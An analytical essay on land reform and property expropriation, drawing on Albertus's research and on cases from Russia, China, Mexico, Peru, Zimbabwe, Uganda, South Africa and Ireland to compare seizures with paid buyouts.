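The political scientist Michael Albertus collected worldwide data on land reforms for his 2015 book *Autocracy and Redistribution*. According to its chapter *Latin America in Comparative Perspective*, more than a third of all countries redistributed land in the last century.

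### Three kinds of land reform

Albertus's data cover every Latin American country from about 1930 to 2008, and other parts of the world from 1900. Kay (2019), in *Land Reform in Latin America*, quotes his definitions of three kinds of reform:

- Land redistribution takes private land for less than its market value, or for nothing, and gives it to the land-poor.
- Land negotiation buys private land at or above its market value and passes it on to the poor.
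- Land colonization gives state-owned land to settlers.

Albertus's "land redistribution" is always expropriation, and his "land negotiation" is a buyout at or above full price. Colonization takes nothing from private owners. Kay would not call colonization land reform, because landlords often favour it as a way to relieve pressure on their own estates.

### Dictators took more land

Albertus's main finding is that land redistribution happened more often under dictatorship than under democracy. He counted 54 episodes of redistribution in 45 countries outside Latin America. Within Latin America, he estimates that governments expropriated and redistributed 128 million hectares from 1930 to 2008 (cited in Davies and colleagues), slightly more than the area of South Africa.

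Albertus's earlier paper, *Democracy and the Threat of Redistribution in Latin America*, gives detailed figures for 19 countries from 1951 to 1990. He called an expropriation extreme if a government took at least 3 percent of the country's cultivable land in one year.

| | Democracy | Dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Years of data, all countries together | 359 | 401 |
| Average share of cultivable land expropriated per year | 0.9% | 1.9% |
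| Chance of an extreme expropriation within five years | 6% | 24% |

The last row comes from a regression that controls for income, population and other characteristics. The result is weaker when Albertus also controls for permanent differences between countries, which removes nine countries from the comparison. Dictatorship then roughly triples the odds of an extreme expropriation instead of multiplying them by five, and the estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. In a simpler test of the 15 countries that had both kinds of government, four (Bolivia, Brazil, Ecuador and Peru) expropriated significantly more land under dictatorship, and none expropriated significantly more under democracy.

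These figures count all the private land that governments expropriated, whatever they paid for it. This may be why the paper's total for 40 years, 140 million hectares, is larger than the later estimate for 79 years. A few upheavals also raise the average for dictatorships, though many other dictators took no land. Nicaragua expropriated 63 percent of its cultivable land in 1979, after the overthrow of the Somoza regime, and that year accounts for about 8 percent of the dictatorships' combined total.

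Extreme expropriation was also much less likely where farming was valuable. The estimated chance was 1 percent for a country with high agricultural output and 23 percent for one with low output. Albertus suggests that owners resist hardest when they depend on land for profit rather than status. But he had to estimate agricultural output from population and year for more than a third of the observations, so this result is less reliable than the one about dictatorship.

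### Why some rulers turn on landowners

A dictator who owes his position to landowners has little reason to take their land. Albertus (2015), in *A Theory of Land Reform*, argues that large-scale redistribution happens only when the people who run the government have split from the landed elite and few institutions can block reform.

Rulers and landowners can split when a foreign power occupies the country, when the two groups differ in ethnicity, or when the economy moves away from farming. The ruler then has reason to expropriate the landowners, because doing so weakens rivals who could fund a coup, and giving the land to peasants can win over those who might otherwise organise against the government.

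Expropriating the old elite also reassures the ruler's own supporters. Officers who helped a dictator seize power may worry that he will abandon them and make a deal with that elite. Destroying it removes his alternative allies, which makes his promise to stay loyal to the officers more believable. Albertus, in *Explaining Patterns of Redistribution under Autocracy*, therefore expects dictators to expropriate early in their rule and to give land to the groups best able to cause trouble, who may not be the poorest.

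This contradicts the assumption in Acemoglu and Robinson's models that a dictatorship acts on behalf of the rich. In the running example, democracy costs the rich 38 percent of their income, so a coup that costs them 10 percent looks worthwhile. But if there is a one-in-three chance that the officers who carry it out will then take everything, the expected loss rises to 10 + 90/3 = 40 percent, and the rich are better off accepting democracy. Albertus thinks this helps explain why 25 of the world's 49 transitions to democracy between 1951 and 1990 took place in Latin America, despite its very unequal landholding.

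Democracies have more institutions that can block a reform than autocracies do. The legislature can refuse to fund it, officials can fail to carry it out and judges can strike it down. If a reform needs the approval of four bodies, and each independently approves 60 percent of reforms, only 0.6⁴ = 13 percent get through. In 1964, Peru's elected Congress passed a land reform law that landowners' amendments had made almost useless. Four years later, a military government took power and carried out a drastic reform. Albertus (2015), in *A Cross-National Analysis of Land Reform in Latin America*, therefore expects democracies to redistribute more when the majority faces few checks, though such democracies are rare.

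The bargaining model of buyouts may explain why these checks lead to paid purchase. In its main example, owners of an asset worth 100 have a 20 percent chance of keeping it in a fight, and the price is between 15 and 45. If courts and legislators raise that chance to 90 percent and nothing else changes, the range becomes 85 to 115, close to full market value.

A government can't buy much land for the poor at that price. Kay reports that from the 1990s the World Bank promoted negotiated reform in Brazil, the Philippines, South Africa and several other countries, but that it reached only a tiny fraction of the rural poor. Venezuela's democratic government did better after 1960, when it could use oil money to compensate landowners.

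In the book's *Introduction*, Albertus (2015) argues that popular protest rarely produces redistribution by itself, and more often affects who gets land once a split has made reform possible. Brazil fits this argument less well. According to Kay, contributors to a book on the country's landless workers' movement found that expropriation began under pressure from the movement and slowed when the pressure eased, although landowners remained powerful in government. But the reform was also fairly conservative, as Albertus's theory predicts without a complete split.

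### Constitutions that departing elites write

Owners can also protect themselves by shaping a democracy before it begins. Albertus and Menaldo (2013) found that democracies redistribute more if the outgoing elite did not write their constitution. The result held for three measures of redistribution, and also when an instrumental variable was used to address the possibility that a strong elite both writes the constitution and prevents redistribution in other ways.

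*Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (Albertus and Menaldo, 2018) uses data going back to 1800 and describes the methods these elites use, which include favourable electoral systems, appointed legislators, constitutional courts and supermajority requirements for change. These methods can be powerful in combination. If the old regime appoints 20 of 100 legislators and a land law needs two-thirds of all votes, reformers who get no support from the appointees must win 67 of the 80 elected seats, or about 84 percent.

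The median voter cannot decide policy under such rules, which may be one reason studies of inequality and taxation have found so little support for the median voter theory. But the protection may not last, because some democracies replace these constitutions. Albertus and Menaldo write that many South Africans now want large-scale redistribution even if it meant giving up democracy.

### Other counts of land reform

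A larger dataset seems at first to contradict Albertus. In *The political economy of land reform enactments*, Bhattacharya, Mitra and Ulubasoglu (2019) compiled 372 major enactments in 165 countries between 1900 and 2010. They found that transitions to democracy made reforms meant to help the poor more likely, and the result held for implemented reforms as well as enacted ones. Transitions to autocracy also had a positive effect, but mainly in analyses that used instrumental variables. Reforms for the poor were also more likely when the head of government moved to the left.

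The two findings are compatible, because Bhattacharya and colleagues classified reforms by their purpose and Albertus by what happened to the owners. A democracy that passes three laws, each buying 1 percent of farmland at full price, adds three reforms to a count of enactments but nothing to Albertus's total for land redistribution. A dictator who seizes 40 percent of farmland under one law adds only one enactment. The dataset also includes reforms even less like expropriation, such as privatising state farms and returning land to people who had lost it (Bhattacharya 2020, *Land and Macroeconomics*).

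More recent work also suggests that democracies tend to choose reforms that respect property. Bagnall (2025), in *Land Reform and Political Change in the Postcolonial World*, identified 123 reforms in 101 developing countries from 1945 to 2020. Of these, 86 were market-oriented and relied on property rights and voluntary transfers, while 37 were state-oriented and used methods such as expropriation and collective farming. Market-oriented reforms were associated with democracy and with conditions set by aid donors. State-oriented reforms were associated with left-wing leaders and were concentrated in authoritarian countries. These totals don't show that most owners were paid, because each reform counts once, whatever its size.

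Kay reports that Ethan Kapstein, who studied American support for land reform during the Cold War, found no strong evidence that reform was more likely under authoritarian governments. Kapstein also thinks Albertus gives too little weight to foreign powers.

### What the data can't show

The line between land redistribution and land negotiation depends on market value, which is hard to establish when owners expect a reform. Suppose land with a secure title sells for 2,000. If buyers think there is an even chance that the state will soon take it for nothing, they will pay only about 1,000. A government that then buys it for 1,000 has paid the market price, but the threat of seizure has cost the owner half the land's value. Land redistribution also includes both owners who receive 95 percent of market value and owners who receive nothing.

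It is also unclear how much land the new owners kept. Albertus's paper on Latin America measures the land that governments took, without subtracting what they gave back. The largest democratic reforms, in Guatemala and Chile, ended in coups that returned much of the land to its former owners. Kay asks whether Albertus pays enough attention to dictators who prevented or reversed reforms. Including them would make dictatorship look more unpredictable than consistently dangerous for landowners.

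More than 80 percent of the redistributive reforms outside Latin America happened when the elite was split and the ruler faced weak constraints. That alone doesn't show that these conditions cause reform. If they were present in 30 percent of all years, reform was about nine times as frequent with them as without them, but if they were present in 80 percent of years, it was equally frequent either way. To address this problem, Albertus ran a global analysis that included years without reform, and the results strongly supported the theory.

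A harder problem is that a reform can cause the split that is supposed to explain it. Landowners may support a government until it announces plans to take their estates. A researcher who looks only at the year of the reform would then find the two sides opposed and might conclude that the split led to the reform. It is safer to look at who supported the ruler beforehand. In Peru, the officers behind the 1968 coup already opposed the landowners, so the split came before the reform.

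Earlier reforms can affect later splits, because landowners who have lost land have less influence over the next government. *Citizen Empowerment Through Land Reform* (Jimenez-Ayora, Mitra and colleagues, 2024) uses a country's past land reforms to measure how much power its citizens have relative to its elite.

The data also leave out threats that never led to a reform. Landlords may evict tenants, support a coup or persuade the government to open state land to settlers, and any of these can mean that no land is expropriated. In Guatemala in the 1980s, the elected president, Vinicio Cerezo, rejected land reform although a small minority owned most of the farmland. A congressman said that anyone who spoke too loudly about redistribution would frighten the landowners and the army. Albertus attributes a democracy's restraint mainly to its institutions, but here fear of a coup seems at least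 as important, as it is in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. Both explanations predict that little land will change hands.

### After the land changes hands

People who receive land from a dictator may not fully own it. In Mexico, the government gave about half the country's arable land to communities whose members could not sell or rent their plots. *Evidence on the Rise and Fall of Property Rights Gaps* (Albertus 2020) studies such incomplete ownership in Latin America from 1920 to 2010 and links it to authoritarian governments. *Coercive Distribution* (Albertus, Fenner and Slater 2018) argues that these policies keep the poor dependent on the regime while weakening rival elites. The old owner can therefore lose much more than the new owner gains.

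Land reform may also reduce output, although the earlier models assumed that dividing a large estate costs little. Mitra, Shifa and colleagues (2026) found in *Redistributive Land Reforms, Agricultural Productivity, and Structural Change* that redistributive reforms substantially reduced output per hectare and the use of machinery. Repeated reforms did more damage, possibly because farmers feared losing their land again. If such losses are typical, a majority has more reason to pay owners for their cooperation, and to stop after one reform, than the simplest models of land suggest.

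Albertus's *Land Power* (2025) extends his work from the causes of land reform to its consequences. According to Library Journal's review, the book examines how two centuries of changes in land ownership, which he calls the Great Reshuffle, have affected economic growth, racism, women, Indigenous peoples and the environment.

According to New Books Network's summary, the book also covers land that moved in the opposite direction, as colonial powers and new nation-states gave Indigenous land to settlers from the 1500s onward. The people who lost it were usually not a rich elite, so the rich are not the only owners at risk. A government can also take land from people too weak to defend it, whether or not a poor majority demands it. Such conflicts may become more common. *Your Land Is Our Land* (Amrith, 2025) cites projections that climate change could displace up to a billion people by 2050,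 many of whom would need land elsewhere.

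## Property taken with little or no payment

In the bargaining model, owners who are certain to lose a fight may have to accept a price close to zero. Russia's landowners were in that position by autumn 1917. The army was breaking up, and villagers had been taking over estates for months. Within two days of seizing power in November, the Bolsheviks issued the Decree on Land, which abolished private landownership without compensation. The decree mostly confirmed what the peasants were already doing. The new government then took over the banks, cancelled the state's debts and, in June 1918, nationalised large-scale industry.

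### Russia and China

War Communism, the policy in force from 1918 to 1921, went well beyond taking property from the rich. The state banned most private trade and sent armed detachments to collect whatever grain peasants had beyond their own needs. A family that expected to lose its surplus had little reason to grow one, so many families sowed less. Petrograd lost about two-thirds of its population as people left to look for food. In 1921, large-scale industry produced about a fifth as much as in 1913, and agriculture about three-fifths. The famine of 1921–22 killed around five million people.

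By one estimate, the richest tenth of Russians received a little under half of all income before the First World War. By 1921 national income was less than half its 1913 level, so the country had lost more income than the rich had received before the war. If the revolution had caused all of that loss, μ would have been larger than θ, and the poor would have done better not to revolt. But Russia had also been through the world war and a civil war.

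In March 1921, faced with peasant revolts and a mutiny at the Kronstadt naval base, Lenin replaced the grain seizures with a fixed tax and let peasants sell what they had left. Farm output was close to its pre-war level about five years later, even though the landlords didn't get their estates back. Peace helped the recovery, but the yearly grain seizures had probably done much more damage than the loss of the estates.

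China's Communists took land on a larger scale without a collapse. They began in 1946 in the areas their army held, where the promise of land also drew recruits for the civil war, and extended the reform to most of the country after they won. By 1953 about 300 million peasants had received some 47 million hectares, more than 40 percent of the farmland. Landlords received no payment, and Party work teams organised meetings at which villagers denounced them. Estimates of the number killed range from several hundred thousand to two million or more.

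China's 1950 land reform law let landlords keep their shops and factories and gave them a plot to farm. Grain output rose from about 113 million tonnes in 1949 to 164 million in 1952. Much of that increase was recovery from war, but the reform didn't prevent it.

Macaulay had predicted that the new owners would be robbed in turn. Something like this happened in the Soviet Union and China, although the state took the land, not a new majority. Stalin forced Soviet peasants into collective farms from 1929, and nearly all Chinese peasants had lost their new land to collectives by the end of 1956. The famines that followed killed far more people than the original seizures.

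### Payment on paper in Mexico and Peru

Mexico's 1917 constitution promised compensation to landowners who lost their estates. It set the price at the land's declared tax value plus 10 percent, and owners had long kept those declarations low. From 1920 the government paid in twenty-year bonds, but most owners never received any, and the bonds soon traded at a small fraction of their face value. Suppose an estate worth 100,000 pesos was declared at 40,000. The official price would be 44,000 pesos. If the bonds sold for 15 percent of face value, the owner would receive 6,600 pesos, less than 7 percent of what the land was worth.

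Landowners in Mexico had little hope of resisting, because villagers had fought in the revolution and many still had rifles. President Lázaro Cárdenas, who distributed about 18 million hectares between 1934 and 1940, gave villagers more weapons to defend their land. A constitutional amendment in 1934 also stopped landowners from challenging the seizures in court. American owners did better because their government pressed their claims. In 1941 Mexico agreed to pay the United States $40 million to settle a range of claims, many of them for farmland.

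In Peru, the largest 1 percent of landowners held 80 percent of private land in 1961. On many highland estates, peasants worked for the owner in return for a small plot that the owner could take back at any time. Between 1968 and 1980, two military governments expropriated about 15,000 properties, or 45 percent of all agricultural land. Albertus examined the records of all these expropriations and found that the generals targeted the largest and most influential landowners.

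Their motives had a lot to do with the army. Landowners had interfered with its budget and training, called on it to overthrow elected governments, and used their newspapers and export businesses against military rulers they disliked. Most of the officers closest to General Juan Velasco, who led the 1968 coup, came from poor provincial families. After the landowners lost power, the two governments doubled the size of the armed forces and increased military funding more than fivefold.

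As Albertus's theory predicts, the land went mainly to the peasants best able to cause trouble, who in this case were the labourers already working on the estates. Landless workers and indigenous communities, the poorest people in the countryside, got little. The government also did not concentrate on the areas where the threat of revolution had been greatest, although the revolt models would suggest that it should have. The policy worked well for the generals. Velasco ruled for seven years and his successor for five, while most Latin American autocrats between 1935 and 2008 lasted less than two.

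Owners received some cash but mostly bonds that matured over 20 to 30 years. Inflation reduced the bonds' value, and hyperinflation in the late 1980s destroyed most of what was left. In 2001 Peru's Constitutional Court ordered the state to pay bondholders the current value of the debt, which started a long dispute about how to calculate that value.

### Zimbabwe after 2000

Zimbabwe's government bought land before it seized any. For the first decade after independence in 1980, the constitution in effect limited it to buying farms from willing sellers, and Britain paid part of the cost. In 2000, about 4,500 commercial farmers, most of them white, still held much of the best land.

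In February of that year, voters rejected a draft constitution that would have let the state take farms without paying for the land itself, though many voted no for reasons other than the land clause. Within weeks, veterans of the independence war and supporters of the ruling party were occupying farms, and the police mostly left them alone. Parliament then passed the land clause as a constitutional amendment. Many white farmers had backed the new opposition party, which nearly won that June's election, so taking farms let President Robert Mugabe both reward his supporters and ruin his opponents.

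The tobacco crop fell from 237 million kilograms in 2000 to about 48 million in 2008, and national income shrank by more than a third. Drought and reckless money printing contributed to these declines. Many farm workers lost their jobs and homes. By 2018, however, the tobacco crop was larger than before the seizures, and small farmers grew most of it under contract to tobacco companies.

Two decades later the government began to pay, partly because it wanted debt relief and new loans. In 2020 it agreed to give the former owners $3.5 billion for buildings, irrigation and other improvements, but nothing for the land. The first payment, in 2025, covered claims of $311 million from 378 farms. The farmers received 1 percent in cash and the rest in bonds that pay 2 percent interest and mature within ten years. If investors require a 10 percent return on such risky debt, a ten-year bond is worth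 about half its face value.

### When the rich are visibly different

In Uganda, as in Zimbabwe, anyone could tell who the owners were. People of South Asian descent were about 1 percent of the population and owned most of the larger shops, factories and plantations. In August 1972 Idi Amin, who had taken power in a coup the year before, gave them 90 days to leave. Some 50,000 or more went, with little more than they could carry. The government took over more than 5,000 firms, farms and estates and gave many of them to soldiers and friends of the regime. Two Asian families had dominated the sugar industry, and sugar production fell from about 140,000 tonnes a year to almost nothing by 1980. In the 1990s, a later government returned thousands of properties in the hope of bringing investors back.

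The legal scholar Amy Chua built a general theory around such groups, which she calls market-dominant minorities, in *World on Fire* (2003). Her examples include the Chinese in Indonesia and the Philippines, whites in southern Africa and the Lebanese in West Africa. In her account, free markets make the minority richer while democracy gives power to a poor majority that resents the minority. Politicians can then win votes by attacking it. The result may be confiscation, violence against the minority, or an end to democracy as the rich ally with a strongman for protection.

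Her cases fit the first half of this theory better than the second. Amin never faced an election. The worst anti-Chinese riots in Indonesia, in May 1998, broke out in the last days of President Suharto's dictatorship, and the elected governments that followed repealed many of the laws that discriminated against the Chinese. Zimbabwe partly supports Chua, since Mugabe turned on white farmers when he was afraid of losing an election. Depending on a strongman can also be dangerous, because the minority loses its protection when he falls or changes his mind. Because Chua looks mainly at places where something went wrong, her book can't show how often rich minorities live safely under majority rule.

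Saumitra Jha's *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (2013) compared peaceful and violent towns in South Asia, some of which had been medieval ports. In the ports, Muslims had an advantage in overseas trade, partly because the yearly pilgrimage to Mecca was also a great market that Hindus could not enter. Hindus could copy a Muslim weaver's skills or seize a Muslim landlord's fields, but they could not take over a trading network that depended on religion, so they gained more by leaving the traders alone and doing business with them.

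Between 1850 and 1950, the medieval ports were about a fifth as prone to Hindu–Muslim riots as otherwise similar towns, even though their populations were more mixed. Between 1950 and 1995, they were still about half as prone. By then Europeans had long since broken the Muslims' hold on overseas trade, so Jha credits local organisations and habits that had grown up around that trade. Because peaceful towns might have attracted more trade, he also used natural harbours as an instrument for where medieval ports developed, and found a similar effect.

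Jha's explanation applies directly to property, although he measured riots rather than confiscation and most riot victims aren't rich. If nobody else can use a merchant's contacts, the majority gains more by leaving him in business than by exiling him. A pure rentier has no such protection, because a field or a share certificate yields the same income to whoever holds it. Uganda's Asians were somewhere in between. Their businesses depended on skills and connections that others lacked, but Amin either didn't realise this or didn't care.

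### What seizure cost the people who did it

| | Who held force | What owners received | Output afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1917–21 | Peasants and Bolshevik forces | Nothing | Collapsed, then recovered after 1921 |
| Mexico, after 1917 | New rulers and armed villagers | Bonds worth little, or nothing | No general collapse |
| China, 1946–53 | Communist army | Nothing beyond a plot to farm | Grain up about 45% from 1949 to 1952 |
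| Peru, 1968–80 | Army | Some cash, and bonds that inflation destroyed | Weak growth in farming |
| Uganda, 1972 | Army | Almost nothing at the time | Sugar nearly gone by 1980 |
| Zimbabwe, from 2000 | Ruling party and war veterans | Late, partial payment for improvements | Fell sharply; tobacco later recovered |

In all six countries, the owners had lost control of the army before they lost their property. The economic damage varied, and was smallest where the new owners had already been doing the work, as Chinese tenants had. A shop in Kampala depended on suppliers who trusted its owner and gave him credit, and those relationships didn't pass to the soldier who was given the shop.

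Seizure can raise output if the old owner was using the property badly. In 1789 the French revolutionaries confiscated the Catholic Church's land and then auctioned it. The economists Theresa Finley, Raphaël Franck and Noel Johnson found that districts where more church land was sold had more productive farms by the mid-nineteenth century. But the buyers were often wealthy townspeople, so this was hardly a transfer to the poor. The clergy also didn't lose everything, because the state at first promised to pay their salaries.

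Some rulers carry out seizures that ruin their economies, probably because most of the loss falls on other people. Suppose that a seizure destroys 100 units of output a year and transfers another 20 to the army, whose members normally receive 1 percent of national income. The soldiers gain 20 and lose about 1 as their share of the destroyed output, so they are about 19 better off, while everyone else loses about 119. A majority that had to bear most of the damage would have a much stronger reason than a small armed group to bargain with the owners instead.

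### South Africa's argument over nothing

South Africa also has a rich and visibly distinct minority, but property owners there can still appeal to independent courts. A government audit published in 2017 found that white people, about 8 percent of the population, held 72 percent of the farmland owned by individuals. According to the foreword of *Agricultural Land Redistribution*, edited by Binswanger-Mkhize, Bourguignon and van den Brink (2009), events in Zimbabwe made land reform a higher priority across southern Africa, but activists and researchers still disagreed about whether governments should buy land from willing sellers or expropriate it.

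Section 25 of South Africa's constitution lets the state expropriate property in the public interest, which includes land reform. Compensation must be "just and equitable", and either agreed by both sides or approved by a court. Market value is only one of the five factors listed for setting the amount. The others are the property's current use, the history of how the owner acquired and used it, the state's past investment in it, and the purpose of the expropriation.

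In 2021 South Africa's ruling African National Congress (ANC) tried to amend the constitution's property clause to explicitly allow expropriation without compensation. It needed 267 of the 400 votes in the National Assembly and got 204. The ANC and the radical Economic Freedom Fighters together had 274 seats, enough to pass the amendment. But the Fighters wanted to go further and put all land in state custody, so they voted against it, which helped to protect owners.

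Parliament then passed an ordinary law. President Cyril Ramaphosa assented to it on 22 December 2024, according to Ngcukaitobi (2025), in *Expropriation Act*, but it was January 2025 before the government published it, and many accounts date the signature to that month. The South African Government's *Expropriation Act, 2024* (2024) repeats the constitution's five factors and adds that "nil compensation" may be just and equitable in some circumstances. It gives four examples:

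- The owner isn't using the land and holds it mainly in the hope that its price will rise.
- A public body holds land that it doesn't need and got for nothing.
- The owner has abandoned the land.
- The state's past investment or subsidy is worth at least as much as the land.

Under the last example, the owner of a farm worth 10 million rand might receive nothing if past subsidies are worth 12 million rand today. The list is open-ended, so a court could also approve nil compensation in other circumstances. But most of the examples concern idle land or land that taxpayers largely paid for, and none covers a working farm bought without state help.

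The Act also addresses price falls caused by owners' fear of expropriation. When setting compensation, officials must normally ignore any change in value that comes directly from the purpose of the expropriation. If land worth 2,000 drops to 1,000 because the state has announced a settlement scheme there, compensation is still calculated from 2,000. The rule helps owners less if fear of land reform has lowered prices across the whole country, since no single scheme caused the fall.

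None of this had taken effect by June 2026, when Moonstone's *SCA’s property rights ruling has lessons for new expropriation law* reported that Ramaphosa had still not proclaimed a starting date. Courts were therefore applying a 1975 law that bases compensation on market value. In April 2026 the Supreme Court of Appeal corrected a lower court that had treated market value as no longer a core consideration. In *NAD Property Income Fund (Pty) Ltd v The South African National Roads*, Unterhalter (2026) held that judges must start from market value and then ask whether the result is just and equitable.

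That case shows how widely estimates of market value can differ. The state had taken about half a hectare for a road. The owner claimed 16.98 million rand, arguing that the road had ruined a site for a shopping centre. That was 89 times the 190,777 rand the roads agency admitted owing. The lower court had awarded 933,510 rand, based mainly on what the owner originally paid per square metre. The appeal judges sent the case back for more evidence.

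In May the same court stopped an expropriation altogether. The city of Tshwane had tried to take land whose occupiers it was supposed to help relocate under an eviction order. In *City of Tshwane Metropolitan Municipality and Another v Summer Season Trading 63* (2026), the Supreme Court of Appeal declared the process invalid because the city had no legal authority to expropriate for that purpose and was in effect avoiding the order.

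Three High Court judges in Cape Town heard five days of argument over the new Act in August 2026, according to Hawker (2026), in *Unpacked*. The challengers included the Democratic Alliance, which governs in coalition with the ANC, and AfriForum, an Afrikaner advocacy group. AfriForum argued that the constitution has no category of expropriation without compensation, as Nemakonde (2026) reported in *Expropriation Act case*. In its written argument, AfriForum (2026) accepts that a fair balance may sometimes put compensation below market value, but it rejects zero compensation because a payment of nothing doesn't compensate anyone. The state's lawyers replied that the challengers were reading the constitution with a dictionary, according to Nemakonde (2026), in *Expropriation Act*. In its filing, the land-rights group AFRA (2026) treats nil compensation as one possible way to meet the claims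 of people whom colonialism and apartheid dispossessed.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. According to AfriForum, the president and the speaker of parliament conceded that, except in urgent cases, the state can't take property until the owner has agreed to the compensation or a court has set it. AfriForum then dropped its request to strike down the whole Act. If the courts adopt this reading, an owner facing nil compensation will normally get a hearing before losing the land. In Zimbabwe, by contrast, farmers could usually argue their case only after the occupiers had arrived, if at all.

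Politics outside the court may matter as much as the judgment. US President Donald Trump cited the Act when he suspended aid to South Africa in 2025, according to *South Africa’s DA Sues Over Land Law* (2026). An analyst quoted in the article saw the lawsuit as a way for the coalition partners to disagree without bringing down the government. Dean Macpherson of the Democratic Alliance, the minister who would have to apply the Act, took no position on its merits and promised to abide by the ruling. Bandla (2026) reported in *Macpherson quizzed about failure to file papers in Expropriation case* that one of the judges suspected this "might be a political decision". The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

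## Landlords and other rentiers who were bought out

Ireland's landlords gave up nearly all their farmland between 1870 and the 1930s, and most received cash or bonds they could sell. Like Peru's landowners, they faced a rural majority that wanted their land, but they also had the support of a rich government that preferred paying to fighting. Governments have bought out other rentiers too, including Japan's samurai and India's princes, who often ended up with much less than the official price.

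### Ireland's landlords and British credit

The share of Irish farmers who owned their land rose from 3 to 63 percent in less than 50 years, according to the Irish Farmers Journal's *Ireland's land questions*. The change began with a fight over rent in the late 1870s, when bad harvests and cheap imported grain reduced farmers' incomes. The Land League demanded lower rents and eventually ownership. During the Land War of 1879–82, tenants withheld rent, resisted evictions and shunned anyone who took over an evicted family's farm.

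Parliament responded in 1881 by letting special courts fix "fair" rents for 15 years at a time. The courts cut rents by about 20 percent in the first round and by about another 20 percent in the second, which would reduce a rent of £10 to £6.40. Landlords whose income had fallen this far were more willing to sell. But few tenants could buy, because the first state loans didn't cover the whole price of a farm.

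The Wyndham Act of 1903 followed a conference at which representatives of landlords and tenants agreed on the outline of a deal. Guinnane and Miller (1995), in *The Limits to Land Reform*, describe how it worked. Landlord and tenant negotiated a price, the state paid the landlord in cash, and the tenant repaid the state 3.25 percent of the price each year. Landlords also received a cash bonus. They could sell the state the land around their own houses and buy it back with the same kind of cheap loan that tenants received, which let many of them replace expensive mortgages.

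The average price was about 22.5 years' rent, and tenants had 68.5 years to repay. On the farm with a rent of £6.40, the price would be £144 and the tenant would pay £4.68 a year, 27 percent less than before. With a bonus of 12 percent, the landlord would receive about £161. Invested at 4 percent, this would bring in £6.45 a year, slightly more than the lost rent.

Whether landlords received full market value depends on the starting date. The £161 was a full price for a rent of £6.40, but at the same 4 percent return, the original rent of £10 had been worth £250. Landlords therefore received about 65 percent of the original value. This figure somewhat overstates how much they lost because of the courts, since farm prices fell in the 1880s and 1890s and rents would probably have fallen anyway.

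Tenants could pay less without landlords receiving less because the British state borrowed cheaply and passed on the benefit. Tenants paid 3.25 percent a year, of which 2.75 percent covered the interest on the land bonds the state sold and 0.5 percent went towards repaying the debt. *Capitalising on the Irish Land Question* (Foley-Fisher and McLaughlin, 2015) shows that these payments didn't quite cover the debt. Investors paid only about £89 for a £100 bond, so the state owed more than it had raised. An official report in 1908 projected that the shortfall, which taxpayers would have to cover, would reach £20 million over the life of the loans.

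Even on these terms the government had trouble finding buyers for the land bonds, so it relied on institutions it controlled. By 1913 the Post Office Savings Bank held 44 percent of them. Private banks would not have lent the money. They could hardly sell a defaulter's farm, because neighbours put pressure on anyone who bought it. The Treasury also worried about the risk, but it was willing to pay for "a really reasonable hope of peace".

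Britain could afford the buyout because its economy was so large. The land bonds never exceeded 4 percent of the United Kingdom's national income, but they were worth around 60 percent of Ireland's in 1914. A self-governing Ireland probably could not have borrowed so much at such low interest rates.

By 1919 tenants had bought about half of Ireland's farmland. By the late 1930s the various schemes had lent £127 million and transferred more than three-quarters of all land on the island. Guinnane and Miller argue that this redistributed wealth but did little to improve farming. Tenants had already been fairly secure, and the same families kept working the same farms. Output per acre rose by less than 7 percent between the 1870s and the 1910s. If a change of owner made little difference to production, seizing the land would not have reduced output much either. The landlords' good price must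 therefore have come mainly from their political strength, including their many seats in the House of Lords, and from British protection.

Landlords who sold later did worse. The 1903 scheme was so popular that the money ran short, and from 1909 the state paid in bonds instead of cash. As interest rates rose, the bonds' average price fell from 85 percent of face value in 1909 to 74 percent in 1913 and 49 percent in 1920. A landlord who accepted £1,000 in bonds in 1909 and sold them in 1920 would have received about £490, when a pound bought less than half as much as it had in 1909. After Ireland's partition, both governments on the island compelled the remaining landlords to sell.

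### The default that cost landlords nothing

Irish farmers repaid their loans reliably at first. In 1920 only 0.23 percent were in arrears, according to Guinnane and Miller. High food prices during the First World War had made the fixed payments easier to afford. The state also limited what buyers could borrow elsewhere, to protect its loans. In one of Guinnane and Miller's examples, a farmer could borrow only £47 against the farm after buying it. As a tenant with a low, court-fixed rent, the same farmer had a tenancy worth about £111 and could have borrowed against much of it.

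When most of Ireland became independent in 1922, its new government went on collecting farmers' loan payments, about £3 million a year, and sending them to London. In 1932 Éamon de Valera's party, Fianna Fáil, won an election after promising to keep the money in Ireland. It stopped the transfers, and the following year it halved what farmers owed and cancelled their arrears. Britain retaliated with duties on Irish cattle and other goods. The two countries settled in 1938, when Ireland agreed to pay £10 million, a little over three years' worth of payments on loans that had decades left to run.

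The former landlords lost nothing by this. Those who had sold for cash no longer depended on the farmers' payments, and Britain kept paying everyone who held the older bonds. Foley-Fisher and McLaughlin (2016), in *Sovereign debt guarantees and default*, found that until then investors had demanded about 0.43 percentage points of extra interest because they did not fully trust the British guarantee.

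Britain had a selfish reason to pay the bondholders. Foley-Fisher and McLaughlin point out that the Post Office Savings Bank held about half of the guaranteed bonds in 1932, so a default would have hurt British savers. Irish voters had in effect broken the bargain at British taxpayers' expense.

### Forced sales in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea

Between 1946 and 1953, the governments of Japan, Taiwan and South Korea made landlords sell land at prices the governments set. Communists in China and North Korea were winning support by taking landlords' fields without payment and giving them to tenants, and the United States wanted its allies to offer tenants land too. The landlords had little power to bargain. American forces occupied Japan. Taiwan's Nationalist government had fled from mainland China and owed nothing to the island's landowners. South Korea's landlords had some influence in parliament,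 but many people associated them with Japanese colonial rule.

All three governments based their prices on harvests, so the prices are fairly easy to compare. If a landlord collects half the crop as rent and buyers want a return of 10 percent, the land is worth 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 years' crop.

Japan's government bought all the land that absentee landlords leased out, and most of what resident landlords leased out beyond one hectare. According to Ouchi's *The Japanese Land Reform*, officials calculated the purchase price in the autumn of 1945, when the official price of 150 kilograms of rice was 150 yen. By 1950 inflation had raised the rice price to more than 6,200 yen, but the land price had not changed. The payment for an average rice field would have been worth about two years' crop at 1945 prices, but by 1950 it was worth only about 5 percent of one year's crop.

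The government had given tenants 24 years to pay, which turned out to be unnecessary. Ouchi says the tenants got the land almost for nothing and some landlords ended up in poverty. Landlords sued, but in 1953 the Supreme Court ruled that the price was constitutional. After a long campaign, the landlords won a modest additional payment from parliament in 1965.

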